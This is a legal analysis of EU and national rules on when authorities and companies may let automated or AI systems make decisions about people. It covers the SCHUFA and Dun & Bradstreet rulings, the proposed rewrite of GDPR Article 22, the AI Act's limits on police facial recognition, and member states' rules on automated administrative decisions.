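The woman known as OQ in the court papers had applied for a loan, and the lender turned her down after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. SCHUFA is a private company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts by comparing them with others who have similar characteristics. OQ asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase entries she considered wrong.

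SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms. It refused to disclose which factors it had used or how it had weighted them, because it regarded these as trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its business partners made the decisions. The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse rejected her complaint in June 2020. She challenged the rejection in the Wiesbaden court, which asked the CJEU whether producing the score was itself an automated decision.

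The CJEU held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. According to the Wiesbaden court, banks refused a consumer loan in almost all cases where the score was low. The CJEU therefore found that the score played a determining role, and declined to treat it as mere preparation for the lender's decision.

The Court gave two reasons based on the purpose of Article 22. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, companies could circumvent the article by having one company calculate the score and another act on it. The applicant would also have trouble getting an explanation. SCHUFA would not owe her one because it had not made the decision, and the bank generally could not give her one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

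According to a 2023 analysis on Verfassungsblog, an academic forum on constitutional law, the real dispute was whether a score could be a decision at all, and the CJEU relied on the Wiesbaden court's description of how lenders behave. The ruling therefore depends on a finding of fact. The CJEU did not set a threshold refusal rate, and the result might be different if another court found that lenders refused only 60% of low-scoring applicants.

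The reasoning applies fairly directly to governments that divide work between offices. Suppose a ministry calculates fraud scores and sends them to municipal benefits offices, which stop payments to nearly everyone above a certain score. The ministry's score is probably the decision under Article 22, even though a municipal official signs each letter. The ministry needs a law that authorises the scoring, and a statute that only lets municipalities decide claims is not enough.

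The law is less certain when a single agency both calculates the score and acts on it. The agency has both the claimant's file and the model, so she does not face the same gap in explanations. But the CJEU's other reason still applies, because the agency could circumvent the article by calling the score preparatory. The better view is that whether the official "draws strongly" on the score matters here too, at least as evidence that the official's role is a formality.

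### How much human involvement is enough

Barristers at Cloisters chambers note in *CJEU’s first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* that the word "solely" has long been a concern. Read literally, it would let an agency avoid the prohibition by having an employee click "confirm". The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling* describes automated processing as "carried out without human intervention", but this description does not settle how much intervention is enough.

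The EU's national data protection authorities said in joint guidelines, finalised in February 2018, that an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. Under the guidelines, a decision is still solely automated if someone routinely applies automatically generated profiles to people without any actual influence on the result. For human involvement to count, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

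Suppose an official at the benefits agency receives 160 flagged claims in an eight-hour day, which leaves three minutes for each. Her screen shows a name, a score and two buttons. Her manager has told her in writing that she may reject any flag, but in a typical week she rejects none. She has the authority to change the decision and, after fifteen years in the job, may well have the competence, but she has nothing on which to base a different decision. Under the guidelines, her approvals do not count as human involvement, so the agency is taking 160 solely automated decisions a day.

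The agency could respond by giving her access to the medical reports and reducing her workload to 12 claims a day. She might still agree with the model on 11 of them, about 92%, because the model is right in most cases. Such a high rate can look suspicious, but it shows reliance on the score only if she would have decided differently without it. The agency could test this by hiding the score on a sample of files and comparing the results.

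In SCHUFA, the CJEU was dealing with lenders for whom a low score almost always led to a refusal. An official who regularly finds reasons in the file to disregard the score is in a different position from those lenders, even if she agrees with it most of the time. A strict lawyer could still argue that an official who reads the file but gives the score great weight is "drawing strongly" on it, so the score remains the decision. That argument goes too far if it means that no official may ever take a good prediction seriously.

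Some kinds of human work do not stop a decision from being fully automated. A clerk who types the claimant's details into the system takes no part in the decision. Checking a random 5% of refusals does not add human involvement to the other 95%, because Article 22 applies to each decision separately. An official who reconsiders a refusal after a complaint provides one of the safeguards that a lawful automated decision needs, but that later review does not turn the original refusal into a human decision.

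Under the GDPR's accountability principle, which the CJEU cited in SCHUFA, the agency must also be able to demonstrate that it follows the data protection principles. Written instructions to exercise independent judgement are weak evidence if the logs show that officials close each file within seconds.

Britain kept the GDPR in its national law after leaving the EU and has since amended it. Under the amended statute, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 22A* sets out, anyone judging whether human involvement is "meaningful" must consider, among other things, how far the decision is reached through profiling. This test does not bind EU courts, but like SCHUFA, it makes the profile's influence relevant as well as the official's conduct.

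A system can meet the AI Act's human oversight duty and still breach Article 22 of the GDPR, because refusals that no person reviews need their own legal basis.

### Dun & Bradstreet Austria: what the agency must explain

The GDPR requires organisations to tell people about any solely automated decision-making and to give them meaningful information about "the logic involved". A person can also request this information under Article 15(1)(h). In 2025 the CJEU ruled on what the response must contain.

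An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria found her credit standing insufficient. SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* (2025) reports that an Austrian court found the agency had breached the GDPR by not giving her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. In the dispute over enforcement that followed, CK brought a case against Vienna's city administration, *CK v Magistrat der Stadt Wien* (2025). Vienna's administrative court asked the CJEU how much the agency had to reveal and what to do about its trade secrets.

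The explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision, according to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025). The organisation has to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can see which of their data it used and how. Giving them a complex formula or an algorithm is not enough, since few people could learn anything from it. It may be enough to tell them how much the result would have changed if their data had been different.

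This kind of explanation could be very useful to the disability claimant. If the agency tells her that the software would have continued her payments had her last medical certificate been less than two years old, she knows that her certificate is too old, and she doesn't need the source code. But such an explanation is less helpful for a model with hundreds of variables, where changing any one of them may make no difference.

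An organisation cannot refuse to disclose information simply by claiming trade secrets. It must submit the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides what the person may see. The Data Protection Hub's summary, *CJEU, judgment of 27 February 2025, C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, describes this as a procedure behind closed doors. A benefits agency that bought its model from a private supplier therefore could not refuse a claimant solely because of the supplier's confidentiality clause.

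The judgment has the same weakness as Article 22, because this right to an explanation is firmly established only for solely automated decisions. An agency that can show real human involvement may therefore owe her less under the GDPR, and she may have to rely on the AI Act's right to an explanation instead.

The defendant in both SCHUFA and Dun & Bradstreet Austria was a public body, but only because it had not obtained what the complainant wanted from a private company. Neither case concerned a decision by a benefits office, and public authorities have duties to give reasons that credit agencies do not.

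### The plan to rewrite Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR, including Article 22. EU lawmakers have not adopted the proposal, which is sometimes called the data omnibus. It is separate from the Digital Omnibus on AI, though both belong to the same package.

| | Current Article 22 | Commission's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | People have a right not to be subject to solely automated decisions | Solely automated decisions are allowed only in the listed cases |
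| Contract | The decision must be necessary for the contract | It can be necessary even if a person could take it |
| EU or national law | The law must authorise the decision and contain safeguards | No change of substance |
| Explicit consent | Allowed | Allowed |

EDRi (2026) objects that the proposal turns a prohibition with limited exceptions into a permission with conditions. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, likewise accuses the Commission of moving away from a general ban. This objection is weaker than it sounds, because "forbidden unless" and "allowed only if" permit exactly the same decisions when the list of cases is the same. The new wording could even be clearer, because it no longer suggests that people have to invoke a right. The risk is that courts, which tend to read exceptions to a right narrowly, might read the permitted cases more broadly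 once the text no longer contains that right.

The change to the contract exception matters more. At present, a company that could easily have a person decide will struggle to show that full automation is necessary. Under the proposal, the fact that a person could decide would no longer count against the company. EDRi expects automation to become the default in employment, credit and access to services, with human intervention reduced to a formality. Industry groups have welcomed the change as a useful clarification, since a lender that processes thousands of applications a day could almost always have employed more staff.

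The proposal would change little for most public authorities. A benefits agency relies on a statute, and the proposal leaves that exception in place. A government would still need legislation to automate benefit refusals, although Liberties, a civil liberties organisation, lists automated welfare among its concerns about the proposal and refers to the Dutch welfare scandal. The proposal would have a greater effect where a public body deals with people through contracts. For example, a municipal housing company that lets flats under ordinary tenancy agreements could find it easier to reject applicants automatically.

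The member states appear unenthusiastic about the change. The first draft from their negotiations was the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), dated 20 February. It seems to have dropped the changes to the structure of Article 22, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026). The Swedish business confederation Svenskt Näringsliv complained about the Council's general direction in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler* ("The Council backs away from simplifying GDPR rules").

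The governments revised the text for another eight months. A June version, the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), would have amended fourteen articles of the GDPR. In the autumn, Germany delayed a vote to promote its own plan, which would exempt some companies, charities and individuals from the regulation (Ströbele Romero, 2026, *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co*). The governments agreed on a position on 21 October. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* describes the position's rules on personal data, AI training, cookies and the reporting of security incidents, but does not mention Article 22. This is consistent with EDRi's reading of the February draft, but does not prove that the October text leaves the article unchanged.

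The EU's data protection regulators adopted a joint opinion on the whole proposal on 11 February 2026. They objected most prominently to its narrower definition of personal data, and the Council has since rejected that definition. The definition matters for automated decisions because Article 22 protects people only where the GDPR applies to the data.

A joint draft report in the European Parliament from June 2026 largely kept the safeguards on automated decisions from an earlier draft by the civil liberties committee, according to MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026). The two members in charge disagree about the purpose of the reform. Marina Kaljurand, a social democrat, rules out compromises on data protection, while Aura Salla, from the centre-right, wants genuine deregulation. They have more than 1,500 amendments to work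 through.

Ströbele Romero expects Parliament's position in February 2027, and the final negotiations can begin only after that. The EU's heads of government had asked for agreement on all such packages by the end of 2026, but this one will miss that deadline. Until the institutions agree, the current Article 22 and the CJEU's reading of it still bind the benefits agency.

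## When may police and border authorities in the EU act on an AI output?

Article 22 of the GDPR does not govern most police work, because the EU has separate data protection rules for authorities that deal with crime. Those rules and the AI Act's provisions on facial recognition come closer than any other EU law to forbidding an AI system from making the final decision. Under the AI Act, police may use a facial match to find a suspect, but they may not arrest that person on the match alone.

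Remote biometric identification means identifying people at a distance by comparing their faces or other bodily features with a database. Facial recognition is the best-known form. The AI Act restricts live identification much more than later searches of recordings.

### Live identification in public places

Article 5(1)(h) bans the use of "real-time" remote biometric identification for law enforcement in publicly accessible spaces. Unlike most of the Act's bans, it covers only use, so a company may sell such a system and a police force may own one. "Real-time" includes short delays, so police cannot avoid the ban by holding the images for a few minutes.

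The ban has three exceptions, each limited to cases where live use is strictly necessary. Police may use the system to search for missing people and for victims of abduction, trafficking or sexual exploitation. They may use it to prevent a specific and imminent threat to life or physical safety, or a genuine threat of a terrorist attack. They may also use it to look for a suspect in a serious crime listed in Annex II, if the maximum sentence is at least four years. The text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5 Prohibited AI Practices* also limits police to confirming the identity of "the specifically targeted individual", which makes it hard to justify checking a crowd against every wanted person.

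Police may use live identification under these exceptions, for example to find a kidnapped child, only if their member state has first passed a law that specifies which of the purposes and crimes it accepts. A member state may accept fewer than the Act allows, or none.

Each use needs prior authorisation from a court or an independent administrative authority whose decision binds the police. The court or authority must find, on objective evidence, that the use is necessary and proportionate and that the police have limited its duration, area and targets. In an emergency, police may start first and apply for authorisation within 24 hours. If the court or authority refuses, they must stop at once and delete the data and results.

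The ban on live identification affects border authorities less than police. Recital 19 excludes border control areas from "publicly accessible spaces", so live identification in a passport hall is high-risk but not banned. Recital 33 preserves identity checks in the person's presence, so if someone refuses to give a name, an officer may run their face through a database without asking a court. An automatic gate that compares a traveller's face with her passport photograph only verifies her claimed identity, which the Act does not treat as remote identification.

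### From the camera to the arrest

Police looking for a kidnapping suspect might, for example, get a judge's permission to run live recognition at a railway station for three days. The judge is the first person the law requires to be involved, but she approves the operation without knowing anything about the passengers it will affect.

The cameras then scan everyone in the station, and no person has to take part in the comparison. If 50,000 people pass through each day and the software wrongly matches one in 10,000, it will produce about five false alerts a day, even if the suspect never comes near the station.

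When a biometric identification system matches a commuter, Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act bars the police from taking any "action or decision" based on the match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. "Action" is broad enough to include sending a patrol to follow the commuter. Recital 73 allows the system's operator to be one of the two, and suggests that an automatic log of their separate confirmations may be enough.

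However, police, migration, border and asylum authorities need not follow the two-person rule where EU or national law provides that applying it would be disproportionate. These authorities are the main users of remote identification, so the exemption could remove most of the rule's practical effect. The exemption has to come from the law, so a police chief cannot grant it. An exempt authority still has the general oversight duty, but that duty does not require anyone to check each match.

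When the patrol reaches the commuter, Article 5(3) forbids any decision with an adverse legal effect on him "based solely on the output" of the live system, with no exemption for urgent cases. An arrest plainly has such an effect. A brief request for his papers is harder to classify, though holding him against a wall for half an hour would be more than a request. Checking his papers may be the only way for the officers to find out that the software is wrong.

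The rules that require a person start at different times:

| Stage | Who must take part | Start |
|---|---|---|
| Switching on the cameras | A court or independent authority | 2 February 2025 |
| Comparing faces | Nobody | No rule |
| Confirming the match | Two people, unless the law exempts the authority | 2 December 2027 |
| Arrest | An officer who relies on more than the match | 2 February 2025 |

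A police force that installs its system before December 2027 may have until August 2030 to introduce the two-person check, because the AI Act gives public authorities a grace period for older systems. Until then, Article 5(3) is the Act's main protection for the commuter between the alert and the arrest.

### Searching recordings later

The ban on live facial recognition does not apply if the police have a recording of the kidnapping and run the face through a database the next day. The AI Act classes this kind of search as high-risk, and Article 26(10) sets the conditions. For a targeted search for a suspect or a convicted person, police need authorisation in advance or within 48 hours, either from a court or from an administrative authority whose decisions a court can review. No four-year threshold applies, so police may use the method to investigate shoplifting.

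Police need no authorisation for the "initial identification" of a possible suspect, provided that they start from objective, verifiable facts directly linked to the crime. The European Commission's summary of the article mentions only "some exceptions", but this one covers one of the most common situations, in which police have shop camera footage of a suspect's face but no name. They do need authorisation to then search for that person in other recordings.

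Police may never run untargeted searches of recordings, without any link to a crime, a threat of one or a specific missing person. As with live use, they may not base a decision with an adverse legal effect solely on the output. Article 26(10) also requires them to document each use in the police file and report on this use every year. These duties start with the other high-risk rules in December 2027.

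In the autumn of 2023, an Austrian man spent two months in pre-trial detention in Serbia because prosecutors in Graz had issued an international arrest warrant for him as the alleged head of a counterfeiting gang. The accusation relied on a video from a supermarket camera, VOL.AT reported. Facial recognition software had misidentified him, according to *Austrian Data Protection Authority finds police's use of ex post facial recognition* by the digital rights group epicenter.works. People issued and carried out the warrant, so human decisions alone did not protect him.

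Police have a reason to describe their system as "later", because live use is mostly illegal and later use is mostly legal. In 2025, Hungary let police use facial recognition against anyone suspected of a petty offence, including people at a banned assembly, who risked a fine of up to €500, according to eucrim's *Hungary*. An offence punishable by a fine cannot meet the four-year threshold. A European Commission spokesperson told Euronews (2025) that the Hungarian law's compatibility with the AI Act depended on whether police used the software in real time or after the event.

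The Hungarian Civil Liberties Union argues in *Hungary’s new biometric surveillance laws violate the AI Act* that the system is live because it can take newly recorded images and identify people through a direct connection to the state forensic institute. The argument is persuasive if the connection works within minutes. If police wait until the evening to identify the morning's marchers, the wording of the AI Act's ban fits less well, although the marchers have the same reason to stay at home. In April 2026, the CJEU ruled that the 2021 law behind Hungary's bans on Pride events breached EU law, according to eucrim. That case was not about facial recognition and did not settle the boundary between live and later identification.

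### The police version of Article 22

The EU's Law Enforcement Directive of 2016 covers personal data that police, prosecutors and similar authorities use to prevent, investigate or punish crime. Its Article 11 restricts solely automated decisions, whether or not the software is an AI system. A border guard may be subject to the Directive or the GDPR, depending on the task. The GDPR generally covers a decision to admit a traveller, while the Directive covers an investigation into smuggling.

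| | Article 22 GDPR | Article 11 of the Directive |
|---|---|---|
| How it binds authorities | Directly | Through each member state's own law |
| Effects it covers | Legal or similarly significant | Adverse legal effects, or significant ones |
| Exceptions | Law, contract, explicit consent | Law only |
| Minimum safeguard | Human intervention, a hearing and a way to contest the decision | Human intervention |
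| Sensitive data | Explicit consent, or a law that serves a substantial public interest | Suitable safeguards |
| Profiling that discriminates on the basis of sensitive data | No separate ban | Banned |

The weaker safeguards in Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive matter more than its stricter rule on consent. A suspect cannot consent to an automated decision, but this makes little difference in practice because a public authority nearly always needs a statute under the GDPR too. Under Article 11, a parliament could let software take an adverse decision about a suspect as long as he can ask for a person to review it afterwards, though recital 38 adds that he should also be able to obtain an explanation and challenge the decision.

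The law must at least provide for human intervention. In July 2026, epicenter.works reported a decision by Austria's data protection authority on a man whom police had photographed at a climate protest in Vienna in March 2023. The police compared his picture with a database of more than 600,000 faces and opened a criminal investigation, which they later dropped. He learned about the search only when he asked for his data.

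The police had relied on a general provision about comparing identification data, which the legislature had written for fingerprints. According to epicenter.works, which brought the complaint, the authority found this legal basis insufficient. It also held that safeguards under Article 11 must be set out in law, so the police's internal measures were not enough. A match followed by an investigation is not obviously a solely automated decision, because somebody had to open the investigation. If other authorities follow the Austrian one, many forces will need a specific statute before they search for a face, even where an officer reviews every match.

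### Air passengers and self-learning systems

The CJEU gave its most detailed explanation of what a human check must involve in *Ligue des droits humains* (C-817/19), a June 2022 ruling on a Belgian human rights group's challenge to the screening of airline passengers. Under the EU's Passenger Name Record (PNR) Directive, airlines send booking data to a national police unit. Software compares each passenger with police databases and with "pre-determined criteria", which are patterns that officials associate with terrorism or serious crime.

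The Directive requires a person to review every automated match individually before the unit passes it on. It also forbids authorities from taking a seriously adverse decision based only on the automated processing. The court upheld the Directive but read it strictly, partly because of the error rate. According to European Commission figures for 2018 and 2019, at least five out of six people the software flagged turned out on review to be wrong matches.

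The court therefore required member states to give reviewers clear and precise rules, with objective criteria for deciding whether a match is sound and whether the software discriminates. The unit must document the review. If the reviewer's conclusion differs from the software's result, the authorities must give more weight to the reviewer's conclusion. Passengers must also be able to understand how the criteria work well enough to decide whether to go to court, although the authorities need not disclose the criteria to them at that stage.

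The court also ruled out self-learning systems that can change the assessment criteria, or their weight, "without human intervention or review". It reasoned that criteria a system can rewrite are not pre-determined. It added that such systems can be so opaque that nobody can tell why they flagged someone. A reviewer would then have nothing to check, and the passenger could not effectively challenge the result.

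Police might argue that this allows them to use a model that learned from old data and has not changed since, if officials approved it. The wording supports that argument, because such a model no longer changes anything by itself. But the court was also concerned about opacity, and a fixed model with thousands of variables can be just as hard to explain as one that keeps learning. The safer course is to let a model suggest patterns and have officials write the ones they accept as readable criteria.

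The ban on self-learning systems is based on the wording of the PNR Directive, so it does not automatically cover facial recognition. The argument about opacity is more general, so a defence lawyer could use it against any police tool whose alerts nobody can explain.

### ETIAS: software approves, officials refuse

The European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS) divides work between software and officials according to the outcome. Regulation (EU) 2018/1240 requires travellers who need no visa, such as British and American tourists, to apply online for an authorisation before a short visit. The EU scheduled the launch for the last quarter of 2026.

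The software compares each application with EU, Europol and Interpol databases, a watchlist and a set of screening rules. The rules flag combinations of characteristics such as age range, nationality, place of residence, education and occupation. If nothing matches, the system issues the authorisation automatically. No human takes part in this final decision, but it favours the traveller, and a border guard can still refuse her entry on arrival.

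A match, which the regulation calls a "hit", stops the automatic approval. Staff at a central unit in the border agency Frontex first check whether the data really concern the applicant. If the match is with someone else of the same name, they remove the hit and the authorisation is issued. Otherwise the file goes to a national unit, whose officials decide whether to grant or refuse the application. The applicant can appeal against a refusal.

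Article 26(6) of the ETIAS Regulation forbids the national unit from deciding automatically based on a risk indicator hit, and requires an individual assessment in every case. If a 24-year-old waiter matches a risk profile, an official must therefore consider whether the waiter himself poses a risk.

Some database hits leave the official much less to decide. If another country has issued an alert refusing the applicant entry, the national unit must refuse the authorisation once it has confirmed the applicant's identity. A person signs the refusal, but the alert determines the result. This refusal is easier to defend than one based on a profile, because the alert rests on a decision that an official in another country made about this applicant.

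### What "solely" leaves open

Suppose an AI system matches a commuter's face to a suspect's photograph. An officer in the control room looks at the two images for three seconds and clicks "confirm", and a patrol then arrests the commuter. Whether the arrest is "based solely" on the system's output depends on what the officer's check contributed to the decision, and the AI Act does not define "solely".

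A court could borrow the GDPR's test of meaningful human involvement. A three-second review by an officer who confirms every alert would probably fail that test, while a careful comparison would pass.

The wording of Article 5(3) supports a stricter test. The article restricts what a decision may be based on, whoever takes it. An officer who arrests a man only because the system matched two faces has made the decision herself, but her only ground is the output. On this reading, the police need some other fact, such as the name on his papers or a link to the victim. Having two people confirm the match from the same photographs would not be enough.

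This reading also fits how facial searches go wrong. The software selects the closest face it can find, so an innocent man it picks out will often resemble the suspect. An officer who compares the same pictures is likely to make the same mistake, but one who asks for the man's identity papers may discover it.

A trained examiner does add something to a software match, as police could argue, because she forms her own view of the face, perhaps from the shape of an ear that the software weighed badly. Police could also argue that a kidnapper may be on a train before anyone finds other evidence to support the match. This argument is weaker, because a patrol can keep the man in sight and check his papers within a minute or two. Arresting him on the match alone would save very little time, and the same practice would put anyone falsely matched at risk of being locked up.

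The stricter reading is therefore better, although the Act does not state it outright. The Act also does not set a minimum time for a check or require officers to record why they believed a match was correct. Without such a record, a court would struggle to tell whether an officer had properly checked the match or only glanced at it.

### Which states allow live use

Germany, Italy and Sweden had all adopted rules for live identification by the autumn of 2026.

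Police in the German state of Hesse started earlier and have been testing live recognition in Frankfurt's station district since July 2025. They began with six cameras and later added two more locations, according to *Large-scale AI-supported video surveillance in Frankfurt city center*, an account by the civil liberties group GFF. GFF and a support centre for sex workers sued in December 2025. One camera points at the centre's entrance, and the centre fears that women will stop coming for help. The claimants argue that Hesse's law is too broad and breaches the AI Act, and they want the case to reach Germany's Constitutional Court and the CJEU. GFF also reports that officers increasingly rely on matches uncritically, although they must still decide what to do after each one.

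In July 2026 the Bundestag, Germany's parliament, voted to give the federal police similar powers at airports and main railway stations and near the borders, but too few members were present for the majority the law needed (Biometric Update, *German lawmakers approve live facial recognition use by federal police*). The Bundestag passed the law in a repeat vote on 25 September (n-tv, *Bundespolizei bekommt neue Befugnisse*, 2026), and the chamber that represents the federal states also approved it (Abendzeitung, *Neue Befugnisse für Bundespolizei*, 2026).

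A critic quoted in DW's *Germany massively expands federal police powers* (2026) said the governing parties had added live recognition to the bill only days before the July vote, without a public hearing on it. The law also allows software that alerts officers to suspicious behaviour, such as a punch. The ban in Article 5(1)(h) would not cover this software because it need not identify anyone. Clara Bünger, an opposition member, warned that the software might wrongly flag an angry passenger pacing the platform as a pickpocket.

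In May 2026, after gang shootings had killed 23 bystanders in three years, Sweden's parliament passed a law allowing police to use live facial recognition. It was due to take effect on 1 July. Police need a court's permission, and in urgent cases they must apply for it within 24 hours, according to Biometric Update's *Sweden authorizes police use of live facial recognition*. The permitted purposes closely follow the AI Act's list.

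Italy's decree has caused more dispute. In late July, Eunews (2026) reported that the EU and Italy disagreed over whether the draft stayed within the exceptions to the ban. The government approved the decree on 4 August. Il Sole 24 Ore's *Facial recognition* explains that the approved text lets the public prosecutor authorise live use for up to 15 days, extendable by another 15. The order must define the area and the people sought, and police must build a separate database for each purpose. By contrast, il Giornale's *Via libera del governo al decreto sul riconoscimento facciale* (2026) described a double check by a prosecutor and a judge.

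If the prosecutor decides alone, a defence lawyer has a good argument against the decision. In *Prokuratuur* (2021), the CJEU held that a prosecutor who directs an investigation and may later bring the charges is not independent enough to authorise access to phone data. Italy could answer that its prosecutors belong to the judiciary, and that the AI Act accepts any "judicial authority".

The decree also weakens the duty to delete data from unauthorised use, because police may keep whatever they "lawfully obtained on another legal basis". Recital 35 of the AI Act contains a similar exception, but only for the input, such as footage that the police already held lawfully, and not for the matches. Italy's data protection authority had asked the government to define the exception more narrowly.

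The Italian decree follows EU law on final decisions. According to a consultancy's summary, noze's *Italian AI Act decrees* (2026), a decision with adverse legal effects may not rest solely on automated processing, and the human operator keeps final responsibility. The decree had still not been published in Italy's official gazette on 10 September. On 1 October, McConvey (2026) reported in *Italy switches on real-time facial recognition* that deployment had begun.

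## Which administrative decisions do EU member states let machines take?

Outside policing, national law usually sets the limit on fully automated decisions. The GDPR lets a member state authorise them by law, and member states have used that freedom very differently. Sweden's general law lets authorities automate almost any kind of decision. Since October 2025, Italy has allowed AI only to support the official who decides.

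Many national rules depend on whether a decision is bound or discretionary. A decision is bound if the law allows only one result once the authority knows the facts. For example, if a city must give a parking permit to anyone who lives in the district, owns a car and has paid the fee, an official who has confirmed these facts has to issue the permit. A decision is discretionary if the law allows more than one result, for example if the authority "may" waive the fee in cases of hardship.

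The argument for automating bound decisions is that two careful officials with the same facts should reach the same result, so an applicant loses little if software decides instead. Where the law grants discretion, the legislature wanted a person to weigh the individual case.

| Law | When an authority may fully automate a decision |
|---|---|
| Germany, general procedure | A legal provision permits it and the decision involves no discretion or judgement |
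| Germany, tax and social benefits | Nothing in the case calls for an official |
| Austria, 2026 reform | The responsible ministry has listed that type of case |
| Sweden | In general, without special conditions |
| Finland | The case needs no individual assessment, or an official has made it |
| France | The authority controls the algorithm and can explain it in detail |
| Italy, if the system is AI | Never, because a person must decide |

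### Germany

Section 35a of Germany's Administrative Procedure Act, as reproduced in Lexmea's *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, lets an authority issue an administrative act (a binding decision in an individual case) entirely by automatic means if a legal provision permits it and there is neither discretion nor a "margin of appreciation". An authority has discretion when it can choose what to do once a case meets the legal conditions. It has a margin of appreciation when it assesses whether a case meets a vague condition and courts largely accept its assessment, as they do with an examiner's mark for an essay.

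In Germany, the legislature, not the authorities, chooses which procedures are suitable for full automation (Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer, 2026, *Germany*). It has chosen few so far. The paper's practical examples are vehicle registration and household broadcasting fee notices. The rule for the fee, *§ 10a Vollständig automatisierter Erlass von Bescheiden*, repeats the condition that there be no discretion or margin of appreciation.

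Germany has separate procedural codes for tax and for social benefits, the latter covering decisions such as stopping a disability claimant's payments. Both codes allow full automation unless there is a reason for an official to handle the case. Neither expressly excludes discretionary decisions from automation, so much depends on how unusual cases reach an official.

Under tax law, a return goes to an official if the taxpayer writes in a special field, the tax office's risk software flags an anomaly, or the office picks the return for a random check. The social code requires the agency to consider relevant facts that the claimant supplies and the automated process would miss, but it does not specify how the claimant can ask for an official to examine them.

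Bavaria's Digital Act of 2022 drops the restrictions in section 35a for the state's own authorities. These authorities must instead check regularly that their algorithms are appropriate, objective and cost-effective. They must also offer advice and hearings by non-digital means, so people can always talk to a person, though that person may not be the one who makes the decision.

Breaking section 35a has fairly mild consequences. According to Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer, scholars tend to regard an automated decision without a legal basis as unlawful but still valid, and a court may treat the breach as an irrelevant error of form. Someone who misses the deadline for an appeal would then usually be bound by the decision. However, the decision may be void if it required discretion that nobody exercised.

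### Austria's reform of 2026

Austrian law has required a human to approve every written decision, including those that machines produce in bulk. On 23 September 2026 the National Council, the lower house of parliament, voted to let authorities issue decisions fully automatically, using fixed rules or AI. Alexander Pröll, the state secretary for digitalisation, gave fee notices and general subsidies as examples. Cornelißen (2026), in *Österreich erlaubt Bescheide ohne Menschen*, reports that the three governing parties voted in favour and the Freedom Party and the Greens against. The upper house's approval was considered a formality, and the law takes effect on publication.

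The government's draft of March 2026 did not exclude discretionary decisions. The official notes to it, the Austrian Parliament's *Erläuterungen*, reason that an authority can settle in advance how it will use its discretion and write the answer into the software. Parliament could still change the draft before the vote, but its safeguards show how the government meant the system to work:

- The highest responsible authority, usually a ministry, has to list the types of case that are simple enough for the available technology.
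- Cases that require health data or other sensitive data also need a basis in a statute that meets the GDPR's stricter conditions.
- People can opt out at the start and have an official decide.
- Anyone who receives an automated decision can object to it. The objection cancels the decision, and an official must decide the case afresh.

The right to object goes further than the human intervention the GDPR requires as a minimum, because the automated decision lapses when the person objects. If such a decision had stopped the disability claimant's payments, her objection would presumably remove the legal basis for stopping them. The opt-out is less useful, since she would have to know at the outset that her case was unusual.

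If an authority automates a type of case that is not on the list, the decision never takes legal effect. The notes base this on a line of Supreme Administrative Court rulings, including one from February 2025, about decisions that no official approved. This rule is much harsher on the authority than the German approach.

Austria's Constitutional Court accepted "computer decisions" as early as 1987. It held that a decision need not be traceable to a particular person's thinking, as long as the authority had a decisive influence on the process. When a program follows fixed rules, the head of the authority can exert that influence by approving the program, because its rules determine every later result. According to the notes, this reasoning applies less readily to machine learning.

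The group epicenter.works objects on similar grounds in its open letter on the bill, *Offener Brief AVG*. It accepts automation for clearly defined, low-risk mass procedures that follow fixed rules, but argues that large language models work fundamentally differently and that the bill takes too little account of this. The government said it wanted a legal framework for future technology, and the group replied that parliament could adapt the law once such systems had proved reliable. The ministry's list partly meets this objection, because no ministry has to include a type of case that only a language model could handle. But it also lets ministries make a choice that Germany's general law reserves for the legislature. According to APA-OTS's *KI in der Verwaltung* (2026), the opposition asked for improvements to the bill but did not reject it in principle.

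The reform also covers benefits that an authority pays without an application. APA-OTS's *Nationalrat schafft rechtliche Grundlagen für KI in Verwaltungsverfahren* (2026) names the existing automatic family allowance as a model. Such payments reach parents who would never have applied. But a parent the software misses gets no refusal, so she has nothing to appeal until she applies.

### Sweden and Finland

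Under section 28 of Sweden's Administrative Procedure Act of 2017, one official can take a decision alone, several can take it together, or the authority can take it automatically. The section does not exclude discretionary decisions from automation or require a list of cases suitable for it. People affected by an automated decision have to rely on the general rules about reasons, correction and appeal.

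The Swedish provision probably does not satisfy the CJEU's ruling in SCHUFA, which requires the authorising law to contain safeguards such as human intervention, because the word "automatically" provides none. Sweden could argue that the safeguards can appear elsewhere in its law, which is plausible for the right to contest a decision but harder to show for human intervention.

Finland added more detailed rules to its Administrative Procedure Act in 2023. An authority may automate a case if it has judged beforehand that such cases contain nothing that needs individual consideration, or if an official has already assessed the parts that do. For example, a caseworker could decide whether an illness prevents someone from working, and software could then calculate the benefit and issue the decision. People must write the processing rules in advance, so an authority cannot use a model that derives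 its own rules from past cases. The person affected must normally be able to ask the authority, free of charge, to correct the decision.

### France and Italy

In decision 2018-765 DC of June 2018, France's Constitutional Council reviewed a law that let authorities base individual decisions on an algorithm alone. It accepted the law because the authority defines the rules and criteria in advance and so does not give up its power. For the same reason, it held that an authority may not rely solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and validation.

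The authority must also be able to explain to the person, in detail and intelligibly, how the algorithm worked in their case. An authority that cannot explain a model therefore cannot use it as the sole basis for a decision, even if the model has stopped learning. The law also bars the use of sensitive data in these decisions, and an algorithm alone may not decide an administrative appeal.

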